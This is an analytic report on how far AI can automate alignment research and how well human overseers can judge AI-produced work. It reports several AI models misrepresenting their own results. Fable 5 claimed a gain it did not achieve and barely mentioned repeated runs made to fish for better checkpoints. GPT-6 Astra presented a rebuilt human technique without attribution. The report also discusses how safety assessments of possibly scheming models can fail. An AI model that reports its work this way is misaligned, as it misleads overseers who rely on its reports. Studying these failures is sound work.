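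In this project, the agents improved faster and ended with a better result when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely described direction. This helped by spreading the agents out, since without assigned directions they soon crowded into a few approaches. But the researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail, so they were apparently not very good at predicting what would work. Wen and colleagues suggest it is debatable whether such research needs taste or just diversity. If diversity is enough, the overseer's job here is much easier than it looks, because writing nine different directions takes less skill than finding the right one.

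The August project on deception and nine other failures included a larger comparison with people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored in the same way as the agents' methods.

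The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. An AI judge didn't rate the human ideas as more original either. On sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it gave the human ideas 36 out of 100 for novelty and the agents' winning methods 39. On power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42.

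But the people had only one attempt and couldn't see how their idea performed or change it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If every method were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 would look about 5 points better than it really is. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would look about 2 points better.

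Noise can't explain all of the result, because the agents' methods also held up on Petri, which wasn't used to choose them. But the Petri check didn't include the human ideas, so the size of the agents' lead over people remains uncertain. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

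Even so, a one-shot idea from a human researcher is hard to justify on cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the GPUs, while paying one person to work on one idea for eight hours costs $1,200.

Chen and colleagues launched 30 runs that each began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. This seems to conflict with the April result. One possible reason is that the August agents ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which needed less direction. Another is that they all began by reading a shared survey of the literature, so they already had plenty of human ideas. A third is that the April researchers gave their agents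 loose directions instead of finished proposals. Nobody has separated these explanations, but only the first implies that human direction is losing its value quickly.

In a newer experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, scores 72%. This result casts doubt on the idea that April's failure showed automated methods work only on small models, although the experiment measured only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix.

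### Choosing the next step in a real project

Day-to-day research involves many smaller choices, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on 129 such choices from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. In each case, the researcher had taken a detour that wasted time. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

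Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't show that models choose better than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the person had gone wrong. On 127 other moments where the person's move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Taking the two sets together, a model that wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% of the time otherwise will win more than half overall only if detours make up more than 68% of the researcher's decisions. Few professional researchers take detours that often. This calculation is rough because many real decisions will be neither detours nor strong moves. The judge may also prefer suggestions written by a model like itself.

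A 64% success rate at the bad moments could still be very valuable to a researcher who recognised those moments and asked the model for a second opinion. A researcher who always took the model's choice would lose their own good moves too. Working well with such a model therefore requires knowing when one's own judgement is weak, and the test didn't measure whether people know this.

### Judging safety proposals

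The fuzziest test measures whether models can tell a good proposal for safety research from a bad one. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the researchers read the proposals for each question, scored each one from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

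At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they placed different weights on importance, novelty and the chance of success. Discussion can quickly clear up a misreading, but researchers who expect different results from an experiment may have to run it to find out who is right.

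Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. It rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident judgements, keeping pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limiting how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. A stricter estimate, using only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

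The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including models that do very well at other kinds of work. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Part of Fable 5's shortfall looks fixable. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have scored below 50% on the other 18. When two proposals answer the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answers it, which the researchers were instructed not to do. Hiding the question improved the models' results on those pairs by 17 percentage points. A developer could probably train this habit away, so the gap between 60% and 77% shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much more people understand than models do.

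Critics have also questioned whether the comparison is fair, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, while the models had no discussion. Before the discussion, the researchers' agreement with each other was close to chance. The reply was that a reasoning model benefits more from extra thinking time than from a staged debate. Fable 5 does improve from 48% to 60% with more thinking time, though the other models don't improve consistently. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another critic calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web, so neither side was at its best.

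A larger problem is that the benchmark rewards agreeing with researchers, who may be wrong, and contains no results from carrying out the proposals. If the ten researchers share a fashionable mistake, a model that avoids it loses marks. This is somewhat worrying because experts' opinions of an idea can change a lot once somebody tries it. *rTaste* (2026) cites an experiment in which experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, and a follow-up in which the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

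Models have done better when there are results to check against. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicted which research ideas would work before anyone ran the experiments. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test cases, but on only 63.6% of a separate set built from 35 ideas that recruited researchers had carried out. Models may be reasonably good at predicting what will work and poor at predicting what safety researchers will like, or safety proposals may be harder to judge. Deciding between these explanations would require running a good number of the proposals.

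In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used later research as the standard instead of asking for preferences. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what people published in 2026. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. Experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which was which, and they rated the AI ideas that no human paper shared lowest. The proposals fell furthest behind the papers on expected success. The expert review matters because a mismatch alone doesn't make an idea bad, since a model might see something everyone else missed.

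This is nearly the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result, which may be because the two studies gave people and the AI different opportunities to test their ideas. In the August project, people had one attempt and the AI had about 150. In IdeaTaste, the AI wrote proposals without running anything, while the human ideas had already held up through months of work and become papers. In both, the side with more opportunity to test its ideas did better. Current evidence therefore can't separate people's ability to come up with good ideas from their opportunity to test ideas and drop the bad ones.

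### Africa's forecast of what stays human

In March 2026, before most of these results, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divided alignment research into four categories by how soon AI would take them over. Africa expected automation to come soonest for tasks that people can specify clearly and check easily, with fast feedback and plenty of training data. He expected work that draws on many fields at once to take longer.

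| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months | An AI Coder did all of it in TasteVal |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Adapting a technique to a new setting | Continued progress, no date | AI matches or beats experts when it has a score |
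| C. Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | AI roughly doubles people's output; no larger change for 18 months | No direct test |
| D. Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions deserve effort | Probably the last to be automated | Researchers 77%, best model 60%, on TASTE |

The forecast has held up fairly well so far. AI has advanced fastest in categories A and B, and people are still ahead on TASTE, the only test close to category D. But TASTE covers only a small part of D, because it involves picking the better of two short proposals, which is much easier than deciding what a whole field should work on.

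The gap in category C matters more, because Africa thinks most research agendas are stuck there. Three of the five he considered lacked precise questions. In the August project, people made the question precise before the agents started by turning deception into a set of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether an AI could have chosen the benchmarks equally well. Africa called the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin and asked readers to tell him about good tests. His evidence on category D was mostly that AI companies hadn't claimed to automate it.

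He also listed developments that could overturn the forecast. One is a better way to check claims about alignment, which would turn some fuzzy work into crisp work. Another is that taste may turn out to be a kind of search, so that a machine could match a person's intuition by trying enough possibilities. The weak-to-strong and ten-failures projects support this where attempts are quick, since 150 half-hour training runs did better than a researcher's considered opinion. Such a search would be much harder when each attempt takes months or when failure is dangerous.

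The forecast also runs only to September 2027, three months before someone starting a year's training now would finish. Even if Africa's forecast is right, humans may no longer be doing the formalisation and judgement by the time that person finishes. He also thinks funders should stop paying for people to carry out specified work and instead invest in researchers with good taste, most of whom are already experienced.

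### Overseers who disagree with each other

For crisp work, the tests weaken premise 2, that trained people are needed to direct the AI and judge its results. The illustrative model counted a month of overseeing as three months of unaided research. If human ideas no longer improve what the agents find, that figure is too high for people who mainly suggest methods. If a month of their overseeing is worth one month of unaided research instead of three, training for the 36-month window is worth 36 × 0.2 × 1 − 3.6 = 3.6 months, down from 18.0.

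The case for overseers therefore rests mostly on fuzzy choices, on which experienced people agree least. Their 53% agreement rate is close enough to 50% that there may be no skill to train, but people with modest skill would also agree about this often. If each pair of proposals has a right answer and researchers make their mistakes independently, two researchers who are each right 62% of the time will agree 53% of the time, because 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53. Confident researchers agree more often, which also suggests that they have some skill and some idea of when their judgement is reliable.

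If individual judgement is this noisy, a company would be unwise to rely on one person for an important decision. Under the same assumptions, the majority view of five researchers would be right 72% of the time, compared with 62% for one researcher. That is a considerable improvement when the decision directs months of AI work, and it would require more overseers than the number of decisions suggests. It works only if the five make different mistakes. People who learned from the same mentors and read the same papers may share blind spots, in which case the fifth opinion adds very little. To get this benefit, the field should train people in different places and under mentors who disagree.

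Everyone in these tests had already worked in research, most of them for years, so the results give some evidence about the value of experienced researchers but almost none about what a year of training would add. TASTE comes closest, with some participants who had only six months of experience, but ten people are too few to show whether the more experienced ones judged better. They may not have, since people develop reliable intuition mainly where they get regular feedback on their choices, and a researcher may wait years to learn whether a fuzzy choice was right.

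## How well people catch errors in research done by AI

An overseer also has to check the research that the AI produces. If checking is easy, a company could rely on a few sensible managers, and premise 2 would give little reason to train specialists. If checking is hard even for specialists, training them may protect less than it seems to.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) relies on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which he thinks holds in many fields, including alignment research. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that people are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a second model points to a suspicious line, a person can much more easily tell whether it is a bug. On this view, an overseer doesn't need to be able to produce the research to evaluate it.

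John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued for nearly the opposite a few months later in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). It opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this usually happens when people buy thinking that they couldn't do themselves. The expert may deliver something that looks right and hides the problems, because experts are rewarded for that. Both sides may believe they understand each other when neither does. Or a well-meaning expert may ignore the confused parts of the request and guess wrongly what the client wanted. A more capable expert doesn't solve any of these problems, because they come from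 the client's ignorance.

Critics replied that this argument would also apply to most office work, where one person pays another to think, yet that work generally goes well because checking it takes less skill than doing it. They also pointed out that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal, they can't recognise one written by a human either.

The comparison with office work is reasonable when the buyer eventually finds out how good the work was. A shop owner who can't read code will notice when the website crashes. But people may not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until it is too late. Leike's software example has a similar limit. Someone who has confirmed ten bugs knows the program had at least ten, but not how many are left, and a safety assessment depends on what is left.

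An argument about alignment can be much easier to read than to write and still be too hard to judge. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and many people who followed the debate couldn't tell who was right. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* raises this example as a worry about training AI on human grades, but disputes that it is decisive.

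The two sides disagree less about training. Wentworth advises people to understand alignment better themselves, because they can then check more of what an AI gives them. One of his critics, who was more hopeful about outsourcing, also wanted people to do alignment research now, perhaps mainly so that they would be better able to automate it later.

### Judging the work and judging how it came about

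Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can read it and try to follow the claims, or you can look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. People usually do some of both. To a police investigator, a detailed and consistent alibi is good evidence only if the suspect would struggle to invent it, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

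People may be able to check human research but not equally good AI research. When you read a colleague's paper, you usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, so you mainly need to look for honest mistakes. You may not have that assurance about an AI that learned to produce whatever its graders approved of, so you have to rely more on the paper itself and need more skill to check it.

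AI can help people evaluate research, for example by splitting the evaluation into smaller tasks or by arguing both sides of a question. Carlsmith doubts that this would let a giant team of average crowd workers assess new research in string theory. He suspects that string theorists would have much the same trouble assessing superhuman string theory. But people who want an alignment MVP only need to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which he thinks is substantially easier.

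If he is right, the gap between the judge's skill and the difficulty of the work matters most. AI help can probably make up for a small gap, and training narrows it. The judge's skill also matters when evaluating the process. Carlsmith describes training an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1 and testing it on difficulty 2, to get evidence of how it will do at difficulty 3, which nobody can grade. Somebody still has to grade the difficulty 2 answers, and a better judge can grade harder problems, so people don't have to extrapolate as far.

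But the best judges may not agree with each other. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an AI "at the level of top experts" would have to meet.

### How a safety assessment can go wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could end up confident in a dangerous model even if the AI isn't deliberately undermining the research. They imagine a series of models, each of which helps people estimate the probability that the next one isn't scheming. If the estimated probability is high enough, the company deploys the next model, which then helps to assess its successor. One correct assessment therefore isn't enough. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that five in a row were right would be about 77%.

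A task can be hard to define precisely but easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They think a safety assessment depends on several tasks like this. Somebody has to decide what tests on weaker or simulated systems imply about the real system, which research to fund, and how to combine evidence from studies that share assumptions. The assessment can fail because a study is wrong or because people combine correct studies in the wrong way.

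Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons the mistakes would be harder to see in research done by AI.

An AI that learns from reviewers' approval will tend to stop making the mistakes they notice but keep making the ones they miss. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI papers have a serious flaw and reviewers catch 80% of those. They reject 16 papers, and 4 of the 84 they accept are flawed, or about 5%. Now suppose more training makes the flaws harder to notice but no less common, and reviewers catch only 20% of them. They reject 4 papers, and 16 of the 96 they accept are flawed, or about 17%. The reviewers will probably think the AI has improved, because they are rejecting a quarter as many papers.

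**Alien mistakes.** An AI agent might make mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. A human reviewer may not think to look for these, because experience with human research teaches people where other humans go wrong. Reviewers who regularly read AI research could learn the mistakes that AIs tend to make, though they would have to keep learning as the models changed.

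AI agents can write far more papers than people can, so there are more errors in total, less time to check each paper, and more chances for studies to depend on each other in complicated ways.

**Arguments people can't follow.** The safety of a very capable system may depend on concepts that humans don't have, and no amount of training would help an overseer with those. This probably isn't the main problem today, because the AI submissions in Jaffe and Sherburn's test contained no components new to the literature.

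Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and then ten AI studies find no sign of it. Each study had a 30% chance of missing scheming if it was there, and none ever raises a false alarm. How far the assessor should lower the 20% estimate depends on how much the studies' blind spots overlap.

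| How the ten studies are related | Chance that all ten miss scheming | Chance of scheming after ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 10% chance of a shared blind spot, otherwise independent | 10% | 2.4% |
| One blind spot shared by all | 30% | 7.0% |

The studies are equally reliable in all three rows, and the assessor sees the same ten clean results. In the middle row, ten more studies of the same kind would leave the chance of scheming at 2.4%. One study with a different method, which also misses scheming 30% of the time but doesn't share the blind spot, would reduce it to 0.7%.

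An overseer who recognises the shared assumption can therefore do more good with one well-chosen study than the agents can with ten. Recognising it requires knowing the subject well enough to see, for instance, that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how a model acquires its character. Even experts will miss some of these links. Bowkis and colleagues note that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them depend on each other.

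They mention selecting and training better judges as a possible remedy, along with better reviewing tools and more structured deliberation. They expect all of these to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited, which is a good reason not to rely on trained overseers alone. But they also point out that if AI splits the assessment into smaller questions, some will still need human judgement, so better judges would help there too.

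### What reviewers found in AI-run projects

These arguments are mostly about future research. In a few recent projects, people who know a subject have closely examined work done by current AI.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who were about as well informed as possible. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data it is not suited to. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and GPUs for experiments.

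On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, and their literature searches impressed the reviewers. The agents' early ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

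Any careful reader could have seen some of the faults. The agent working on tables tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the same question, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Other faults were visible only to someone who knew the field. Nguyen recognised that the paper did only a fraction of what earlier work had already done. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper and whose forecast of automation appears above, found that one of its measures might be circular. Both reviewers complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered, even though the agents had rewritten the papers for readability.

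The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they ran the study. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result probably isn't specific to one model.

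But because both papers were so poor, the study shows only that experts can reject bad work, not that they would find the one serious flaw in a paper that looks good, the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Ordinary peer review gives little reason for confidence that they would. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

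*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a case in which the write-ups themselves were misleading. Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the part that followed the task's rules achieved only 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, though it claimed one.

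Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which could raise the score by luck. The repeats are described in Fable 5's logs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but they appear only in passing in its write-up and not at all in Sol's. Both write-ups included detailed descriptions of techniques that did little, and barely any acknowledgement of the existing methods behind them. Little of this was directly false, so a reader could have checked every sentence and still been misled.

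The reviewers needed access as well as skill to catch these problems. Even an experienced researcher could not have learned about the repeated runs from Sol's write-up alone, while a fairly junior one could have found them in the logs. Knowing the literature mattered more for checking claims of novelty. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human technique in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it and never mentioned where the idea came from. A reviewer who didn't know the technique could easily have thought Astra invented it.

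Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have believed it, but someone who has run such experiments would probably suspect the setup first.

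In November, the group repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average. That score doesn't reduce checking by 82%, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which part of the output is wrong. Checking becomes unnecessary only when the output is reliably acceptable. Basic charts had already reached that point, and Hong and colleagues removed them from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time.

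Models are likely to stop making many of these mistakes soon. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. As the obvious faults disappear, reviewers will have to work harder to tell whether anything else is wrong.

### What AI help does for the reviewer

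Kirgis and colleagues also tested AI as a reviewer. Each agent could send its draft to another agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious. On the tables paper, for example, it objected that six failed attempts don't establish that nothing would work, which was Nguyen's main criticism.

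The AI reviews were much worse at showing which faults mattered. They listed fatal faults among many minor complaints, and the agents treated all of these alike, adding caveats when they should have started again. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports.

So the experts' advantage was mostly in weighing the faults, a narrower skill than premise 2 seems to require, but an important one. A non-expert with the AI reviews would have had a fairly complete list of the faults and might have rejected both papers for that reason alone, or might have believed the lenient tool. Since neither paper was good, Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

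Hong found that AI models preferred their own output to better human work, so an overseer who asks a model to compare its research with a person's may get a biased answer. Using a copy of the same model as a second reviewer probably won't correct this, because the copy has the same bias.

The cleanest way to measure what expertise adds would be to have experts and non-experts judge the same AI research, with and without AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, using tasks that specialists find easy to judge and other people find hard. They would treat the specialists' verdict as the right answer and measure how much closer to it the non-experts get with help. A training programme could add a group of its new graduates. If the untrained group gave the right verdict 60% of the time and the trained group 75%, about 150 judgements from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting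 the difference. Collecting these judgements would cost little compared with training even a small cohort for a year.

Such a test can't reveal mistakes that the specialists share, because it treats their shared judgments as correct. To find those, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research whose outcome is known but too recent for the model to have seen. People and models would judge the work as it stood before the outcome, and the outcome would show who was right.

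### Whether a few experts are enough

Thorough reviewing is slow. Suppose an expert needs three days to review a paper and works 230 days a year. Ten experts can review about 770 papers a year. If agents produce 10,000 papers a year and 5% are seriously flawed, ten reviewers who chose papers at random and never missed a serious flaw would find about 38 of the 500 flawed papers. They could estimate fairly accurately how often the AI's papers are seriously flawed, but more than 90% of the flawed papers would go undetected.

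But a company doesn't need to check every paper. If its safety assessment depends on 30 of them, the same ten experts could review those in about two weeks. The volume of AI research is therefore a weak argument for training many reviewers, provided that somebody chooses the right 30. Bowkis and colleagues warn that letting an agent choose them means trusting its judgement about what is important. The people who choose would need a broad view of the field, so this is probably a job for experienced researchers.

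The variety of AI research is a better argument for having more reviewers. Nguyen and Africa judged so well because each had spent months on the question the agent was trying to answer, and neither could have judged the other's paper as well. Expertise this deep is narrow, so the number of experts a company needs depends more on how many subjects its safety assessment covers than on how many papers its agents write. If the assessment depends on 20 quite different subjects and each needs two independent reviewers, ten people are unlikely to be enough. But companies may not pay for 40, and the small number of overseer positions remains a problem for anyone training to fill one.

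This gives some support to premise 2, even for people who will never be among the best researchers. Someone who has just spent several months of a fellowship on one question may judge AI work on that question better than a more senior researcher who has never studied it. They may know which baseline is misleading or which result nobody could reproduce. But this advantage lasts only as long as the subject matters to the safety assessment, and it may help little if the AI uses methods that didn't exist during the fellowship.

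## Interviews, surveys and programme records on the supply of researchers

Whether a company can find two independent reviewers for each of 20 subjects depends on how many researchers there are and how quickly others can join them. In September 2025, about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations, up from roughly 300 in 2022. Not all of the 620 were alignment researchers, because technical AI safety also includes security and tests for dangerous abilities. About another 500 people worked on policy, advocacy and related work.

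These numbers are rough because they cover only organisations known for AI safety, and the staff numbers are mostly estimates from public websites. They miss academics who do similar work under another name, and many groups in China. They count only 15 people at OpenAI, while reports in 2026 put its safety staff at about 200, probably partly because the reports define safety more broadly. But even a generous count is small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

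The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, the count of 620 would rise by 130 in a year. Research fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, or 15 to 19 for each added job. If the true workforce is three times the count and grows equally fast, there are still five or six graduates per added job. Some graduates return to university or replace people who leave, so these ratios don't give the chance of being hired, but they do suggest that the field is not short of people who have finished a fellowship.

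### The shortage of people who can supervise

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field lacks. Their main answer was senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops, so an organisation may have money for ten new staff but nobody to supervise them. It then hires only people who need very little supervision. A few large organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

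Hiring managers rely mostly on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague who has. Fellowships help because managers can watch someone work for months. For everyone else, getting hired can be very slow. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A process that long would take up most of a crunch time lasting one year.

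Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described a similar shortage in January 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, and the non-profit FAR.AI was doubling. At that speed, new staff soon have to manage others. Kidd said that some OpenAI managers have 10 to 20 people under them, and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Teams that large may work if the staff are experienced, but a manager with 18 people and a 40-hour week has only about two hours a week for each, even without doing any research.

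The evidence from fellowships is more mixed. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while the programme expected to take about 80, so a lack of willing mentors didn't limit that cohort. But mentoring two people for a few months is a much smaller commitment than employing them, and MATS didn't think all 87 would be equally good mentors. These figures are consistent with a shortage of supervisors if the shortage is mainly of people who can supervise juniors for years.

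Research managers could relieve some of the load on mentors. They help with planning, deadlines and people, and they don't need to be great researchers. If a research manager took over half of the mentor's work in the illustrative model, the mentor would spend 1.8 months instead of 3.6. But MATS found that demand for research managers is growing too, and Kidd says they are hard to hire because they need both research experience and people skills.

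### What AI tools do to the demand for newcomers

The people MATS interviewed reported that AI tools tend to help experienced engineers more than junior ones. They said experienced engineers notice and correct bad designs from AI, while junior engineers often accept them and somebody later has to rewrite the work. The organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems.

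MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments within an established line of research, connectors start new lines, and amplifiers manage people and projects. Most organisations still want iterators, but most of the technical organisations expect that within two years AI will do more of the daily experimental work, making connectors more valuable.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hardly anyone hires connectors, because people who are good at starting new lines of research usually already lead an organisation. Kidd expected amplifiers to be the most sought after within a year or two. A newcomer who trains as a connector may therefore have to raise money for their own project. Iterator jobs may be gone by the time a newcomer has trained for them.

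These are impressions from 23 conversations, and the interviewees were partly predicting their own future hiring. MATS ran a similar study in 2024 but hasn't formally checked how well its predictions held up. The claim about junior engineers comes from their managers, who may remember the bad code and forget what the juniors got right. An experiment that gave both groups the same tools and tasks would be better evidence.

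### Why it is hard to spot an independent researcher

Organisations told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. During a fellowship, the mentor has often chosen the research question and steers the work every week. A good paper at the end is evidence that the pair can do research together, but the fellow's own ability to choose a question becomes clear only when they have to choose the next one.

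Some organisations nevertheless asked for shorter trials. Four-week trials would let them see four or five times as many candidates, but would leave out most of the research. That could be sensible for finding people who can work in one particular team. It would make identifying independent researchers even harder, because nobody shows much independence in four weeks.

Applications are also a poor guide to how well people will do. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme at MATS (2026), which made around 120 offers. In three earlier cohorts, all the information in the applications combined accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were unrelated to mentors' ratings. This may understate the test's value, because most people who did badly on it were never rated. Still, a programme that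 relies heavily on such tests will turn away some people who would have been very good.

Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but the scores were so closely correlated that they amount to one general impression. A fellow who writes clearly and is pleasant to work with could easily get a high mark for judgement as well, a problem that matters most when choosing overseers.

After the summer 2023 programme, MATS staff thought it plausible that one to five fellows would account for most of the cohort's impact. They also thought that nobody could judge this until three to twelve months after the programme. If a few people do most of the good, a mistake in selection could matter a lot. The average value of training might be high even if training the typical fellow achieves very little, and accepting more people is worthwhile mainly if it adds another of these exceptional fellows.

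### How fast the number of mentors can grow

Trainees can become mentors, so a shortage of mentors might in time cure itself. Suppose each mentor trains three people a year, one in ten of them becomes a mentor two years later, and no mentor leaves. The number of mentors in year *t* is

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + 0.3\,M_{t-2}$$

because the people trained two years ago, three for every mentor at the time, supply 0.3 new mentors each. If the pool grows by the same factor *g* every year, then

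$$g^2 = g + 0.3, \qquad g = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2.2}}{2} \approx 1.24$$

The pool grows by about 24% a year and doubles in a little over three years. Small changes to the assumptions make a considerable difference:

| Share who become mentors | Delay | Mentors who leave each year | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 years | none | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 years | none | 42% | 2.0 |
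| 1 in 20 | 2 years | none | 13% | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 years | none | 18% | 4.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 years | 10% | 16% | 4.7 |

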